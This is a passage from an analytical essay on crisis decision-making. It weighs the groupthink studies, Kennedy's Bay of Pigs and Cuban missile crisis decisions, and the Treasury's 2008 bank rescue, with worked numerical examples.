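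Stress and lack of time mattered surprisingly little, given that experiments have found both can impair judgment. A cabinet with several days and a large staff may be able to cope with pressure that would overwhelm a student with 15 seconds. Most of the decisions in the sample may also have been stressful, which would make the effect of stress hard to detect. We therefore can't conclude from this result that a cabinet with two hours will decide as well as one with two weeks.

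*Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996), an earlier study of the same 19 crises, suggests which features of a group its leader should try to change. Faults were more common in groups that had no tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure, overestimated themselves, had closed minds or pressed members to agree. A recent failure or members' similar backgrounds made no difference, although McCauley had counted similarity among the best predictors of groupthink. This is useful to a prime minister, who can quickly change how a meeting runs but can't replace the cabinet.

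Schafer and Crichlow's 2010 book, *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the work to 39 cases from nine administrations and added leaders' personalities to the analysis. In a review, Fulton (2010) praised its exhaustive statistics but thought Schafer and Crichlow were reluctant to give up their model where their own analysis did not support it. Running many tests on only 39 cases can also produce significant results by chance. A researcher who tests 20 independent factors with no effect, at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" result.

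### What coders know and what records leave out

Knowing how a crisis ended can bias judgments of how well the decision was made. Anyone who counts the faults in the Bay of Pigs decision already knows that the landing failed. Aldag and Fuller cite a 1986 study by Guzzo and colleagues in which people who learned of a bad outcome inferred that the process had been bad. Both teams had different people rate process and outcomes, but this does not solve the problem, because the people rating the process and the historians they rely on still know how each crisis ended.

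Even a moderate bias could matter. Suppose procedure had no effect on outcomes, but coders found half a standard deviation more faults for every standard deviation by which the outcome of a crisis was worse. They would find a correlation of about 0.45 between faults and bad outcomes.

Welch thought that incomplete sources on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises, undermined the study's conclusions. Important records of that crisis were only then becoming available. *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Welch and Blight, introduced transcripts of meetings of ExComm, the group that advised Kennedy. Herek, Janis and Huth replied to Welch's criticism in the same journal issue it appeared in, with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

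A single misjudged case could weaken the correlation considerably without eliminating it. Suppose again that the correlation was 0.64, and that the missile crisis scored 1.5 standard deviations better than average on both procedure and outcome. Dropping that case would lower the correlation to 0.59. If its procedure was actually 1.5 standard deviations worse than average, correcting the score would lower the correlation to 0.41. The greater worry is that if coders could misjudge the crisis with the best records, they could also have misjudged any of the other 18.

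Random mistakes in counting faults usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the true link could be stronger than the published one. Mistakes inflate the correlation when they depend on the outcome, for example because official inquiries look for faults after a disaster but not after a success. Coders could reduce this bias by working only from minutes and memos written before anyone knew the result, although they would still recognize a famous crisis and know how it ended.

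More cases would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not hindsight bias. With 100 crises instead of 19, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.64 would narrow to between 0.51 and 0.74. In *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, Keller, Yang and James blame a shortage of data for the lack of rigorous tests of theories about decision-making. They propose expanding large existing datasets to include how leaders made their decisions.

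### Easy crises and famous ones

Good procedure and good results may also go together because some crises are easy. A president who faces a weak opponent can hear every adviser, and would probably win without their advice. If difficulty correlated at 0.6 with both procedural faults and bad outcomes, faults and bad outcomes would correlate at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) even if procedure had no effect. Adjusting for difficulty would then reduce a correlation of 0.64 between them to about 0.44.

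Schafer and Crichlow's finding that the situation mattered little is a partial answer, because stress and lack of time are only part of what makes a crisis hard. Leaders may have months to think about a crisis in which every option is terrible.

Experiments avoid this problem because every group gets the same task, but they provide only mixed support for better procedure. Callaway, Marriott and Esser (1985) had groups of students work on Lost at Sea, a survival problem with objectively scored answers. Groups with a set procedure for deciding took longer and did no better. A 1984 experiment also found no effect at first, but when the researchers regrouped the teams by how close-knit their members said they were, very close-knit teams without a procedure had made the worst decisions. In a 1991 experiment by Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld, groups whose members had to answer for the decision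 made better and less risky choices.

Outside the laboratory, Choi and Kim studied 30 company teams and found a weak correlation of −0.21 between procedural faults and performance, which was not statistically significant. With so few teams, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.53 to 0.16, so the result is compatible with procedure having no effect or a fairly strong one.

Historians may also favor crises that make good stories. Suppose governments handled 50 crises carefully and 50 carelessly, and half of each group ended well, so procedure made no difference. Historians write about 20 of the 25 careful successes and 20 of the 25 careless failures, because these have a clear moral, but only five of the 25 careful failures and five of the 25 careless successes. A researcher who relied on their books would conclude that 80% of careful decisions succeed and only 20% of careless ones do.

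Herek and colleagues, like Schafer and Crichlow, avoided the mistake of studying only disasters, but both teams had to choose crises that someone had described in detail. Both samples therefore presumably leave out crises that good procedure prevented altogether.

### Careful decisions that went wrong

Two American rescue attempts show how much can go wrong after a careful decision. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Ford sent marines to an island where he thought the crew might be. The crew was not there, and the Cambodians released the sailors while the marines were fighting. Forty-one American servicemen died, 23 of them in a helicopter crash during preparations for the rescue.

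In April 1980 President Carter sent eight helicopters into Iran to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The mission needed six to continue from a landing site in the desert, but only five were fit to fly. Carter called off the mission, and eight men died when a helicopter hit a transport plane as the force was leaving.

Tetlock's team found that the policymakers in both cases had been far more vigilant than groupthink theory would predict. But a 1984 analysis by Smith found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the Iran decision. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who opposed the mission, was also away when Carter's other advisers first agreed to it, though Carter let him state his objections a few days later. Esser finds Tetlock's team more persuasive because Smith's analysis was more casual.

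Luck played a large part in the failed rescue in Iran, but planners can estimate the odds of bad luck. If each helicopter had a 90% chance of being fit to continue, and breakdowns were independent, the chance of having at least six out of eight was 96%. If each had a 75% chance, it was only 68%. A dust storm could worsen the odds by disabling several at once. A cabinet can debate thoroughly whether to attempt a rescue without noticing that the plan depends on an optimistic estimate of each helicopter's reliability.

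Choi and Kim point out that the groupthink model covers the decision but not how people carry it out. They contrast the Iranian mission with Israel's 1976 rescue of hostages at Entebbe in Uganda, which succeeded because it was carried out well. Outcomes also depend on what opponents do. The *Mayaguez* crew came home partly because Cambodia decided to release them.

These cases show that good procedure doesn't guarantee a good result, but it could still improve the odds. Luck that affects careful and careless governments equally makes a real benefit of good procedure harder to detect, and it cannot make a benefit appear where there is none.

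### What careful procedure is worth

Better procedure probably improves results in foreign-policy crises. Two sets of cases from different periods both link the two, and neglecting an option or risk could plausibly do harm. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Hindsight and easy crises probably inflate the published correlation, while random coding errors and luck weaken it. A cautious guess is a true correlation of 0.2. If half of all decisions were careful and half ended well, this would mean that 60% of careful decisions succeeded, compared with 40% of careless ones.

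Even a benefit of this size can justify a short delay. In another invented case, an attack has done £10 million of damage, the damage doubles every 12 hours until the government acts, and a bad decision would cost an extra £100 million. Careful procedure that cuts the chance of a bad decision from 60% to 40% is then worth £20 million. The government should spend an hour on it, which adds about £0.6 million of damage (10 × (2^(1/12) − 1)), but not a full day, which adds £30 million.

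The figures may not apply to technical policy. The presidents in these studies mostly dealt with war and diplomacy, which their advisers had spent their careers on. When a new technology fails, a cabinet might survey every option, consult its experts and prepare a contingency plan, and still choose the wrong remedy because nobody present knows the cause. The experts rated outcomes for their effects on national interests and conflict, so their ratings don't measure whether careful groups are better at diagnosing a technical fault.

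One advantage of technical decisions is that engineers can often test a correction on a few machines first, whereas Kennedy could not try a blockade on a small part of the Soviet navy. In the earlier example of the hospital AI system, the minister could have had one hospital disconnect from the internet and run some old cases through the system again. If the system still marked dangerously ill patients as fit to wait, she would have known within the hour that disconnecting the other hospitals would not help.

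## Kennedy's two Cuban decisions

President Kennedy could not test either of his two major decisions on Cuba beforehand. In April 1961 he let about 1,500 CIA-trained Cuban exiles land at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces killed or captured nearly all of them in less than three days. In October 1962 Kennedy got the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba without a war. His brother Robert, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy advised him both times, so a difference in talent can't explain why the second decision ended so much better.

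The two decisions involved largely the same people, but the situations were less alike. Kennedy had almost three months to think about the landing, so it doesn't fit the definition of an acute crisis well. Only his last choice, about air strikes, took place within hours.

### The plan Kennedy inherited

President Eisenhower approved the first version of the plan in March 1960. The CIA would slowly build up guerrilla groups inside Cuba, at a cost of $4.4 million. But Castro received large shipments of Soviet-bloc arms, and his police kept arresting the CIA's agents. By November the agency had switched to a plan to land a small army on a beach, hoping that the shock would start an uprising. Kirkpatrick (1961), in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, the CIA's own inquiry into the failure, found that the landing had replaced the resistance it was meant to support.

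Some of them had doubted this early on. In November 1960 aides told Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, that a landing by 1,500 to 3,000 men was "unachievable" unless the Defense Department joined in. Bissell briefed Kennedy, then president-elect, two days later. The political scientist David Barrett found no evidence that Bissell passed on the aides' judgment (*The Two Stories About the Bay of Pigs You Never Heard*, History News Network).

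In February 1961 the CIA told Kennedy that within about six months only a large organized military force could remove Castro. The project created other pressures. The exiles were restless in their camp in Guatemala, the Guatemalan government wanted them gone, and the rainy season was near. If Kennedy cancelled the project, the exiles would go home and tell everyone about it.

Kennedy's main worry was that the world would see the operation as an American invasion. The CIA first proposed a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to the Escambray mountains, where the exiles could hide and fight as guerrillas if they lost the beach. The State Department objected that this was too conspicuous, and between 13 and 15 March the planners replaced it with a quieter landing at the Bay of Pigs, which had a suitable airfield. But eighty miles of often impassable swamp separated the new site from the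 mountains, according to Vandenbroucke's *The “Confessions” of Allen Dulles*. Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, went on believing that the exiles could escape to the mountains.

The people best placed to notice such problems had little part in the planning. The CIA's chief of operations received at least two explicit warnings that the project was in trouble and declined to get involved. The agency did not fully consult its senior technical staffs. The Joint Chiefs heard the final plan only in an oral briefing, so their staff could not study it. The Cuba Study Group, which investigated the failure for Kennedy, found that top officials had met ad hoc, without considering written operational plans or arranging for anyone to record their decisions.

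On 15 April eight of the exiles' bombers attacked Castro's airfields and destroyed about half his air force, by the CIA's estimate. A second strike was due at dawn on 17 April, as the exiles landed. Kennedy told Rusk the evening before to cancel it unless there were overriding reasons not to. Rusk invited Bissell and General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director, to telephone the president and object. They declined, although the project's military chief, Colonel Jack Hawkins, had just warned Bissell that cancellation would be a disaster. Rusk concluded from this that the strike was not vital. In the morning Castro's remaining planes sank a supply ship and drove the others away, and the exiles ran out of ammunition two days later.

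Hawkins wrote in May 1961 that the cancellation had "doomed the operation", according to the National Security Archive (2026). Bissell's office largely agreed in its rebuttal of Kirkpatrick. Jack Pfeiffer, a CIA historian, later called Kirkpatrick's inquiry biased, though the Federation of American Scientists reports that the agency thought Pfeiffer's draft too polemical to publish. The troop numbers support Kirkpatrick. Warner (1998) notes in *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* that the planners knew Castro could bring up 13,500 regular troops within 12 hours. Even with control of the air, the exiles would have had to hold 40 miles of coast while outnumbered nine to one.

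### Groupthink or a misled president

Janis blamed the way Kennedy's group talked. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, set out his objections in a memo but said little in meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him not to push further because the president had made up his mind. Rusk knew that three officials outside the group had strong objections but did not pass them on. The president asked sceptical questions, but he let the CIA answer each doubt at once instead of finding out who shared it. When he went round the table for votes, he skipped Schlesinger.

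A rival interpretation mainly blames the CIA's handling of Kennedy rather than his group's deliberations. In 1965 Allen Dulles, the former CIA director, drafted an article defending himself but never published it. In handwritten notes that Vandenbroucke found, Dulles admitted that he and his colleagues had let Kennedy believe the landing could be quiet enough to deny and still set off a revolt, even though a revolt needed as much publicity as possible. They had also raised no objection when he ruled out combat by American forces. They feared that arguing would make him more opposed to what they needed, and they expected him to authorize whatever it took once the alternative was defeat.

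They had a precedent from 1954, when Eisenhower sent extra planes to save a failing CIA operation in Guatemala, even though this risked exposing the American role. Bissell probably also expected an assassin working for the CIA to kill Castro before the exiles landed.

Dulles wrote the notes in anger, to argue that Kennedy had lacked the will to win. But the admissions damage his own side, which makes them easier to believe. He was less reliable on the landing site. He maintained that the planners had told Kennedy it would be much harder to escape from the Bay of Pigs, but Bissell later conceded that they had never made this clear.

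The historian Gleijeses (1995) concluded that the CIA and the White House each wrongly assumed they understood each other. This describes Kennedy's side well but seems too kind to Dulles, who knew that the president had misunderstood and chose not to correct him. The CIA's papers were also misleading. On 11 March the agency estimated that Cuba had 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other active opponents. A month later it put the total at nearly 7,000 "insurgents", while intelligence reports showed the resistance collapsing. Kirkpatrick thought "insurgents" included people who merely disliked Castro.

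A franker meeting would probably have exposed only some of the plan's flaws. Schlesinger could have made a stronger case against the landing, but he presumably didn't know that Bissell's aides had called it unachievable, or that Dulles was counting on American help. Those facts would have come out only if Kennedy had questioned people like Hawkins directly, or demanded a written answer to the obvious question of what would happen if the exiles were trapped and he refused to send troops. But anyone in the group could have found the swamp on a map. The CIA's lack of candour best explains why the group believed in the plan, but the group checked so little because it was deferential.

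Politics mattered as well. Documents released since Janis wrote suggest that Kennedy judged his options largely by how much they would hurt him politically. This would explain why he kept making the landing quieter and weaker instead of cancelling it or backing it fully.

### Six days in secret

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October and called together the advisers who became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). Dulles and Bissell had left the CIA by then.

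For years the best-known account was *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) notes that Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, helped put it together. We can now check the memoir against the president's recordings of the White House meetings, which he made without telling most participants. For meetings held elsewhere, historians rely on notes.

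On the first day almost everyone leaned towards bombing. Kennedy said the United States was certainly going to destroy the missiles, and the discussion was mostly about how many other targets to hit. That evening McNamara suggested a naval blockade to stop more weapons arriving.

Kennedy spent much of 17 October campaigning in Connecticut so that nobody would suspect a crisis, while his advisers argued without him. On 18 October they learned of sites for longer-range missiles. That afternoon Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister and did not reveal what he knew. That night, after the last meeting, he dictated a note recording that opinion had moved towards a blockade.

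On 19 October, the Joint Chiefs pressed Kennedy to bomb Cuba, and the head of the air force compared a blockade to appeasing Hitler at Munich. Kennedy then left for another campaign trip. At the State Department, his advisers split into two teams, one to write a paper arguing for a blockade and the other to write one arguing for an air strike. The teams swapped papers, criticized each other's and rewrote their own. The process took about a day and was close to the "multiple advocacy" that Alexander George later recommended.

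Kennedy came back on 20 October, pretending to have a cold, and chose the blockade. An air force general told him the next day that even a large strike was not certain to destroy every known missile. He announced the blockade on television on 22 October.

Kennedy said in an interview that December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. He was not a neutral witness, but the recordings support his account. Secrecy gave him more time and kept Congress from demanding an attack.

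### Gaps in the discussion

The recordings suggest that the group used its six days less well than it might have. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, calls the discussions intellectually poor. ExComm never systematically worked out why the Soviets had sent the missiles, and talked mainly about Berlin and American credibility. Nobody suggested that the Soviets might be protecting Cuba from invasion, although the United States had sponsored one the year before and some of those present knew of secret raids since then. On the first day, Kennedy compared the Soviet move to a hypothetical American deployment of missiles in Turkey, and an adviser had to remind him that the United States had already put missiles there.

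The group also passed quickly over private diplomacy. On 18 October Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged Kennedy in a letter to approach the Soviets privately before acting publicly, since he could still use force if they refused. A reasonable objection was that the Soviets could have dragged out the talks while they finished the missiles, or announced the missiles on their own terms. But Bernstein finds little sign that anyone in ExComm seriously argued for Bohlen's approach, so the group never weighed its risks against those of acting publicly first.

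A blockade gave the Soviets time as well. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, so if it failed, Kennedy might have to bomb missiles that were by then ready to fire. In *Talk at the Brink*, a sociologist's study of the recordings, Gibson found that the group sometimes settled on a course only after people had stopped discussing its most frightening consequences. The blockade is his main example. People raised the danger of a later attack in the first days, but as support for the blockade grew, they interrupted one another when it came up or stopped mentioning it. This is one of the faults Janis identified in group decisions, though he counted the missile crisis as a success. In this case it may have helped, because every option had some terrible consequence, and a group that dwelt on all of them might not have chosen any option.

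The recordings also contradict Robert Kennedy's portrayal of himself as the leading voice for restraint. Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* describes him as a hardliner who preferred air strikes to a blockade. The written notes are more mixed, and show him opposing a surprise attack on 21 October because it would resemble Pearl Harbor. In Stern's account, President Kennedy was the most consistent in resisting his more belligerent advisers.

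### The missiles in Turkey

The blockade took effect on 24 October, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered in a private letter to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he added a public demand that the Americans remove their 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Most of ExComm opposed the trade, because Turkey and the other NATO allies might think that the United States was selling them out. Kennedy kept returning to it that day. He said most people would find it fair, and that he could not easily go to war over missiles of little military use. That afternoon the group learned that a Soviet crew had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. ExComm had earlier planned to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy held off.

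Several advisers proposed accepting the offer in the first letter and leaving Turkey out of the reply. Kennedy doubted that this would be enough but agreed to send such a reply. He then met a smaller group, and Rusk suggested telling the Soviets privately that the United States would remove the Jupiters. Robert Kennedy took this message to the Soviet ambassador that evening, on condition that it stayed secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on 28 October.

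Discussion therefore had most of its effect in the first week, when it moved Kennedy and his advisers from an air strike to a blockade. On 27 October it produced the public letter, but the majority would probably have refused the trade, so Kennedy bypassed them and made the decision with a smaller group. We can't be sure the trade was necessary, since Khrushchev may already have decided to give way, but it made him less likely to refuse.

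Only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of the trade, and it stayed secret for some 25 years. Sorensen and Schlesinger wrote admiring histories in which Kennedy won by standing firm. Vice President Johnson didn't know about the trade. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have been more willing to negotiate over Vietnam if he had known. That is speculation, but a government can hardly learn from a crisis when its leaders believe a false account of how it ended.

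### What ExComm did not know or control

Bernstein found that ExComm planned as if nobody would misunderstand an order or make a serious mistake. It was wrong about this several times, and it was also missing one crucial fact:

- **Tactical nuclear weapons.** The Soviets had nearly 100 short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba, some of them for use against an invading army. They also had about 42,000 troops there, roughly four times the American estimate. McNamara learned of the warheads only in 1992. Moscow had told its commanders not to use them without permission, but it probably had no physical means of stopping them.
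- **Submarines.** American ships harassed Soviet submarines to make them surface, unaware that each carried a nuclear torpedo. One captain apparently came close to firing his, though accounts differ on how close.
- **A stray U-2.** On 27 October an American spy plane on a routine flight near the North Pole wandered into Soviet airspace. American fighters with nuclear-armed missiles took off to protect it.
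- **Military routine.** An American general broadcast an alert one step short of war without encoding it, and a base in California test-launched a long-range missile. The Soviets could have taken either for the start of an attack.

Good procedure helped with the first of these dangers, even though nobody in the room knew the danger existed. ExComm decided against an air strike for other reasons, including that it might miss some of the missiles and that the Soviets would likely retaliate in Berlin. An air strike would probably have led to an invasion, which would have put American troops within range of the warheads. The blockade kept them off the island. A government that starts with the less violent step has some protection against dangers it has not thought of.

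Kennedy's procedure did not protect him from the submarines, which his blockade made more dangerous, or from the pilot who lost his way. None of these incidents led to war, partly because of luck and partly because people he did not command showed restraint. McNamara later concluded that leaders cannot manage such crises and must avoid them. The Kennedy administration might have done more to avoid this one. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, endorses Stern's judgment that the administration bore a substantial share of the responsibility. The Bay of Pigs was one reason Cuba and the Soviet Union feared an American attack on Cuba.

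Kennedy's decisions in 1961 and 1962 can't be compared to show whether the better result in 1962 came from better procedure or an easier starting point. He consulted more widely and heard more options in 1962, but he also started with none of them under way. In 1961 he had inherited an operation that had already begun, with more than 600 exiles in the force by the end of January. The 1962 crisis could also have become the standard example of failure if events at sea had gone badly for even an hour.

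Leaders can still limit how long they depend on luck. Nobody knows how likely a mistake was to lead to nuclear war on each day of the public confrontation, but suppose the chance was 2%. Over the six days from 22 to 28 October, the total risk would have been about 11% (1 − 0.98⁶). If Kennedy had refused the trade and the standoff had lasted two weeks longer, the total would have reached about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). Giving up 15 missiles that he considered nearly useless was a small concession to avoid that added risk.

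## The US bank rescue of autumn 2008

In September 2008 the US Treasury had to write complex technical policy during a financial panic, whereas Kennedy's decisions on Cuba had mainly concerned war and diplomacy. Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, later called it the worst financial crisis in global history. American banks held huge amounts of securities backed by home mortgages. As house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, nobody could tell which banks had lost too much to survive. Within four weeks of the first major failure, Congress had authorized $700 billion to buy these securities, and the Treasury had decided to buy shares in the banks before buying any of the securities.

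The fullest inside account is *The Financial Crisis* (2009) by Phillip Swagel, who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time of the rescue. Swagel admits that readers will find it defensive, but he is frank about the Treasury's disorganization. Several economists criticized his account in comments published with it.

### Lehman and AIG

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September, after officials failed to find a buyer. The next day the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), made an emergency loan to keep the insurer AIG from failing. In March the Fed had financed the sale of a smaller investment bank, Bear Stearns.

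Whether the Fed could lawfully have saved Lehman is still disputed. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018) quotes Bernanke's testimony that a rescue would have been illegal, alongside the economist Laurence Ball's conclusion that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan. Swagel thinks the firm was insolvent, but he concedes that the Fed could in principle have lent against any assets Lehman had not already pledged, essentially as it did with AIG, and that this might have allowed a more orderly closure. The law therefore doesn't fully explain why officials treated the two firms differently. They also expected AIG's failure to do more harm, because AIG had $1 trillion in assets and insured many families' retirement savings. And they thought investors had already had time to prepare for Lehman's failure.

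Many investors had not prepared for Lehman to fail. The Reserve Primary Fund was a money market fund, a type of investment that people treat almost like a bank account. One of its managers told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that, after the rescue of Bear Stearns, he had assumed the government would rescue Lehman too (*Crisis and Panic*). On 16 September the fund announced that its Lehman debt was worthless and that its shares had fallen below their usual price of one dollar. Investors then withdrew money even from funds that held no Lehman debt. Money market funds normally made short-term loans to large companies, and some of those companies now told the Treasury that they might not be able to pay their staff.

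The economist Frederic Mishkin argued that AIG's collapse did more damage than Lehman's because it was more surprising. The two firms failed a day apart, so market prices can't show whether he was right.

### Three pages for $700 billion

On 17 September the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, told his staff that any policy must be simple, overwhelming and explicitly approved by Congress. The following evening he and Bernanke warned congressional leaders of a severe threat to the economy. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft of what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). It would have allowed the secretary to spend $700 billion over two years on "mortgage-related assets" and barred any court from reviewing his decisions.

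Senators from both parties complained about the lack of detail. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell by almost 9% that day. The Senate passed an amended bill on 1 October, and the House passed it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171. President Bush signed it the same day.

The panic got worse the following week, when the Dow Jones share index fell by 18%. The extra interest that banks charged one another on one-month loans to cover the risk of default rose from about 2.5 percentage points to nearly 3.5. Between 9 and 13 October, Treasury officials and their lawyers wrote terms for investing directly in banks. On 13 October Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks, and all nine accepted the terms. On 12 November he announced that the Treasury would not buy the bad assets.

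Paulson's officials give different dates for his change of mind. Swagel places it after the law passed and insists that the plan to buy assets was sincere. In *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018), Jester, Nason and Norton, three officials who designed the capital investments, recall that Paulson told Bush before the final vote that a capital programme would probably be necessary. When the bill passed, he asked them how soon they could buy assets and how to put money into the banks. He may well have intended to do both. But if he already expected to need capital investments, the public debate before Congress voted was about the wrong remedy, asset purchases.

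### Why buying bad assets adds no capital

A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold everything and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses, so lenders are frightened of a bank with very little of it. In this invented example, a bank starts with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debts, and its mortgage securities then lose $6 billion in value. The last two columns show the result if the government buys the securities at their market price, and if it instead buys $6 billion of new shares in the bank.

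| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | Government buys the securities | Government buys shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good loans | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Mortgage securities | 20 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Cash | 0 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Debts | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Selling the securities gives the bank cash to repay depositors who want their money back, but its capital stays at $2 billion because it has swapped one asset for another of equal value. If it then lost $4 billion on its other loans, it would be insolvent. If the government had bought shares in the bank instead, it would still have $4 billion of capital after that loss.

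The government could restore the missing capital by paying the original $20 billion for the securities. It would then spend $20 billion instead of $6 billion, and $6 billion of the $20 billion would be a gift to the bank. A sale for $14 billion could even wipe out $4 billion of the capital the bank claimed to have, if the bank had not yet admitted its whole loss and still listed the securities at $18 billion.

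Swagel replied, reasonably, that news of a buyer with $700 billion might itself raise the price of the securities. If the bank's securities rose from $14 billion to $16 billion, its capital would double to $4 billion, even if it never sold any. This could have worked in a milder panic, but in 2008 prices would have had to rise a long way. Jester and colleagues estimated that banks held about $2 trillion of distressed assets, nearly three times the size of the fund.

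The purchases would also have been slow. There were more than 20,000 mortgage securities, each backed by its own pool of loans, and the Treasury planned to set prices through auctions in which banks competed to sell. It would have bought a few hundred million dollars' worth at the first auction, in December, and $5 billion to $10 billion a month at later ones. Officials thought they needed to spend at least $200 billion to make a difference, which would have taken 20 to 40 months at that rate.

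### The "Break the Glass" memo

The Treasury had written down both remedies six months earlier. After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari drafted a memo on what to do if the whole financial system ran short of capital. They discussed more than a dozen versions with the Fed and others in the Treasury. In April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they and Paulson took it to Bernanke under the title "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", a reference to a fire alarm behind glass.

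The memo offered four options:

- buy the bad assets from banks
- leave the assets with the banks and insure them against further losses
- buy stakes in the banks
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee, so that fewer borrowers would default.

It envisaged a fund of $500 billion, based partly on an outside estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgages.

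The first option became the three-page draft, and the third became the main rescue. Officials used the second in November, when they guaranteed $306 billion of assets at Citigroup, one of the nine banks. The guarantee calmed investors only briefly. It covered a small part of the bank's $2 trillion balance sheet, and outsiders did not know which assets it included. The fourth option never got the large expansion the memo described.

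Despite months of preparation, the government had not settled how to carry out any of this. When the law passed, the Treasury had no working auction. Its plan for buying stakes depended on matching sums from private investors, and by October hardly any investors were willing to put in money. The shares officials wanted to buy did not count as the best grade of capital under the Fed's rules, so the Fed had to change them. The government also had no good way to close a failing investment bank, although the Bear Stearns crisis in March had shown that it might need one.

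Swagel blames politics for much of this. The economy was still growing in April, and he thought Congress would never approve such a fund until the system was close to collapse. Jester and colleagues add that asking for the money and being refused might have started the panic. The economist Luigi Zingales was critical in his comment on Swagel's paper, asking what people would say about a hurricane plan that only started working two months after the hurricane.

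There was no law in April for political reasons, but Treasury lawyers did not need a vote to draft terms for buying shares or to check them against the Fed's rules. A small team could have done this over the summer, although a leak would have been dangerous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that policymakers were "ill prepared for the crisis". The memo still saved time, because Paulson could turn to an option that his staff and the Fed had already discussed.

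### Homeowners and conditions on the banks

The switch to buying shares meant less help for homeowners. The law directed the Treasury to help borrowers avoid losing their homes, but mainly by easing the terms of mortgages it bought. Once Paulson decided not to buy any, this part of the law had little effect. The economist Alan Blinder pointed out that the law mentioned preventing foreclosures 12 to 15 times, and that the Bush administration spent none of the TARP money on it.

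That autumn, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed that the government cover half of a lender's loss if the lender reduced a borrower's payments and the borrower defaulted anyway. The lender would receive nothing if the borrower kept the home. Swagel objected that this rewarded lenders for failure. He preferred a Treasury plan from October 2007 that would subsidize borrowers' interest only while they stayed in their homes.

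He was right about the incentives, but this was a reason to choose the subsidy. The Treasury adopted neither scheme. Paulson wanted to save the money for further bank failures, and members of Congress did not want to vote openly to help people who had borrowed too much. (Zingales thought they were right.) The Obama administration introduced a version of the subsidy in March 2009.

Critics also thought the banks got their money too easily. The Treasury bought non-voting shares that paid a 5% annual dividend, rising to 9% after five years. It limited executives' pay only modestly and did not require banks to lend more. Paulson told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he could not see how to force them to, although he conceded the programme could have been more effective in this respect. Banks could also keep paying dividends to their existing shareholders. If the bank in the example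 took $6 billion from the government and paid out $1 billion, its capital would be $7 billion instead of $8 billion.

The Treasury's defence was that it had no legal power to make a healthy bank take the money. If only weak banks had accepted, lenders would have known which ones to avoid. Jester and colleagues believed that a ban on dividends would have kept many banks out. But Paulson could still put pressure on banks. He warned the nine chief executives that any bank that refused, and was later found by its regulator to be short of capital, might not like the terms if it had to come back. He could probably have got those nine to suspend their dividends for a year. The thousands of smaller banks would have been harder to persuade because they could have stayed out.

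### How the two remedies score

The plan to buy assets starts well on the five tests of a coherent technical policy but does badly on the later ones. Officials had largely diagnosed the problem, since the April memo already described a shortage of capital. But buying assets at market prices would have done little to fix the shortage, and the Treasury could not have bought them quickly enough.

Buying shares passes the first three tests. The Treasury offered the nine banks $125 billion at once, and by late January 2009 it had invested $194 billion in 317 institutions. Capital alone does not stop frightened lenders from withdrawing their money, so the FDIC guaranteed banks' new debt at the same time. The extra interest on loans between banks fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to about 1, still twice its level before Lehman failed. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the share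 purchases rather than the guarantee.

The rescue as a whole fails the fourth test, consistency. Officials protected the creditors of Bear Stearns and AIG but not those of Lehman, and investors could not work out the rule. The programme for buying shares was more consistent because it offered strong and weak banks the same terms. As a result, however, the weakest banks did not get enough, and Citigroup needed another $20 billion within six weeks.

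The result on the fifth test is mixed. The rising dividend gave banks a reason to repay, and eight of the first nine had done so by December 2009. But investors did not know what would make the Treasury change its policy. Swagel admits that the Treasury explained its reasons so poorly that outsiders struggled to predict what it would do next.

### Confusion or correction

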